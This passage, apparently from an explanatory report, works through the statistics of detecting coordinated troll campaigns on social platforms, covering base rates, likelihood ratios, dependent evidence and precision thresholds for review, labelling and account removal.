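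People who post AI-written text under their own names are harder to separate from covert accounts, because they may not mention the AI. Suppose a detector that relies partly on writing style wrongly flags 20% of these people and 1% of other genuine users. The overall false-positive rate is about 2% if 5% of genuine users post AI-written text, and 6.7% if 30% do. With 94% recall and a base rate of 0.5%, that increase would lower precision from about 20% to 7%, even with the same campaign and detector. A false-positive rate measured on posts from before ChatGPT would not show the increase.

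### Judging groups instead of single accounts

Evidence from several accounts can overcome a low base rate. The calculation is simplest with odds, where a probability of one in 1,000 is 1:999. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence from a campaign divided by the probability of seeing it from genuine accounts. A flag from the 2024 detector has a likelihood ratio of 94% / 1.75%, or about 54. It raises the odds from 1:999 to about 1:19, which is the same 5% probability as before.

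Now suppose an analyst examines groups of 20 accounts that comment on the same posts, and one group in 1,000 is a campaign. A weak detector flags 60% of campaign accounts and 20% of genuine ones. Each flag multiplies the odds by 3, and each account without a flag multiplies them by 40% / 80%, or 0.5. One flag alone raises the probability from 0.1% to only 0.3%. If the detector flags 12 of the 20 accounts, the combined likelihood ratio is

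3¹² × 0.5⁸ ≈ 2,076

The odds that the group is a campaign are then about 2 to 1, or 68%.

But multiplying the ratios assumes the members of a genuine group trigger flags independently. Suppose genuine groups react to a major event on one day in 20, and on those days the detector flags 60% of their members, as it does in a campaign. The combined ratio falls from 2,076 to about 20, and the probability of a campaign falls from 68% to 2%. Adding more accounts cannot raise the ratio above 20, because on one day in 20 a genuine group looks just like a campaign. The members of Congress who tweeted about the State of the Union address caused this kind of false alarm.

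Signals from the same accounts can also be dependent. If two accounts post the same message with the same link, detectors of identical text, shared links and similar meaning will all flag that one act. Multiplying their three likelihood ratios would count the same evidence three times.

Evidence from unrelated occasions is more useful. If the group looks like a campaign on three separate days, and genuine groups do so independently on one day in 20, the combined ratio is about 20³, or 8,000, which raises the probability of a campaign to about 89%. A supporters' club that reacts to every match would break the assumption of independence too.

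*Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) combines two signs of coordination, distortions in a population's overall activity and repeated use of the same accounts. Its controlled simulation has 2,000 coordinated accounts that take turns acting and 20,000 normal ones. Each normal account decides independently whether to take part in each interval. The simulation therefore leaves out things that lead real users to act together, such as supporters' clubs and breaking news, and false alarms could be much more common among real users.

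A wrong verdict on a group also affects all its members. Meta's *Security* page describes taking down each adversarial network as a whole. This makes it harder for a real adversarial network to survive, but if the flagged group were actually a supporters' club, every member would lose an account.

### Thresholds for review, labelling and removal

The right threshold depends on what happens to a flagged account. A platform should act if the probability that the account is fake exceeds

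cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of wrongly doing nothing)

If removing a genuine user is 99 times as harmful as leaving a fake account in place, the platform should be at least 99% sure before removing anyone. Sending a genuine user's account to a human reviewer is much less harmful, so a lower probability is enough. Doing nothing also lets harm grow when the account is fake, as Xiong and colleagues point out.

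The table lists suggested precision targets for three actions. For each target, it shows the highest false-positive rate that would meet it, assuming 94% recall and one troll in every 1,000 accounts. It also shows how many genuine accounts a tester would have to check, with no false flags, to support that rate with 95% confidence.

| Action | Precision | Highest false-positive rate | Genuine accounts to check |
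|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | 10% | 0.85% | 350 |
| Cautious label or identity check | 90% | 0.01% | 29,000 |
| Removal | 99% | 0.001% | 315,000 |

Review can be worthwhile even when most alarms are false. At 5% precision, reviewers would examine about 18,400 accounts to find 940 trolls. If each account took ten minutes, they would spend just over three hours per troll found. In *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024), Smith, Ehrett and Warren look for campaigns using only public data. They would consider their method successful if it substantially reduced the number of accounts that people need to inspect. Checking only accounts active in a disputed election discussion could also raise the base rate, and therefore the precision.

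*Social Cybersecurity Chapter 13* (2020) recommends choosing a threshold with high precision when a decision requires few false alarms, and one with high recall when missing bots is worse. This advice is sound only if precision is measured on data with a realistic base rate. A threshold with 90% precision on a balanced test set could have less than 1% precision on the platform.

Someone should check flagged accounts before they are used as training examples. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) warns that false alarms in a dataset built by a detector are not random errors, because they were selected by the same rule as the true cases. At 5% precision, 19 of every 20 "trolls" in the new training set would be genuine users with the traits that the detector already treats as suspicious.

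Labeling an account needs a higher threshold than sending it for review because a label can harm the account's owner. Labeling a genuine user a state-run troll publicly accuses them, so that label should meet the same standard as removal. A private request to verify the account does less damage. False positives may also fall mostly on one side of a political dispute, as they did on Telegram, so a platform should check the false-positive rate for each side before attaching labels.

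For removal, 99% is a demanding target. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports average precision of about 91% for content removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) shows how rarity affects such figures. The company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content, yet about one removal in ten was a mistake. Losing an account usually harms a person more than losing a post, so account removals should meet a higher standard.

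Error rates can also change after testing. Meta reported that in late 2025 a bug briefly more than doubled its false positives. A platform should therefore keep checking a sample of its decisions, offer appeals, and require separate evidence, such as login data, that the same operator controls the accounts before removing them. A test on 629 genuine accounts is far too small to justify automatic removal where only one account in 1,000 is a troll.
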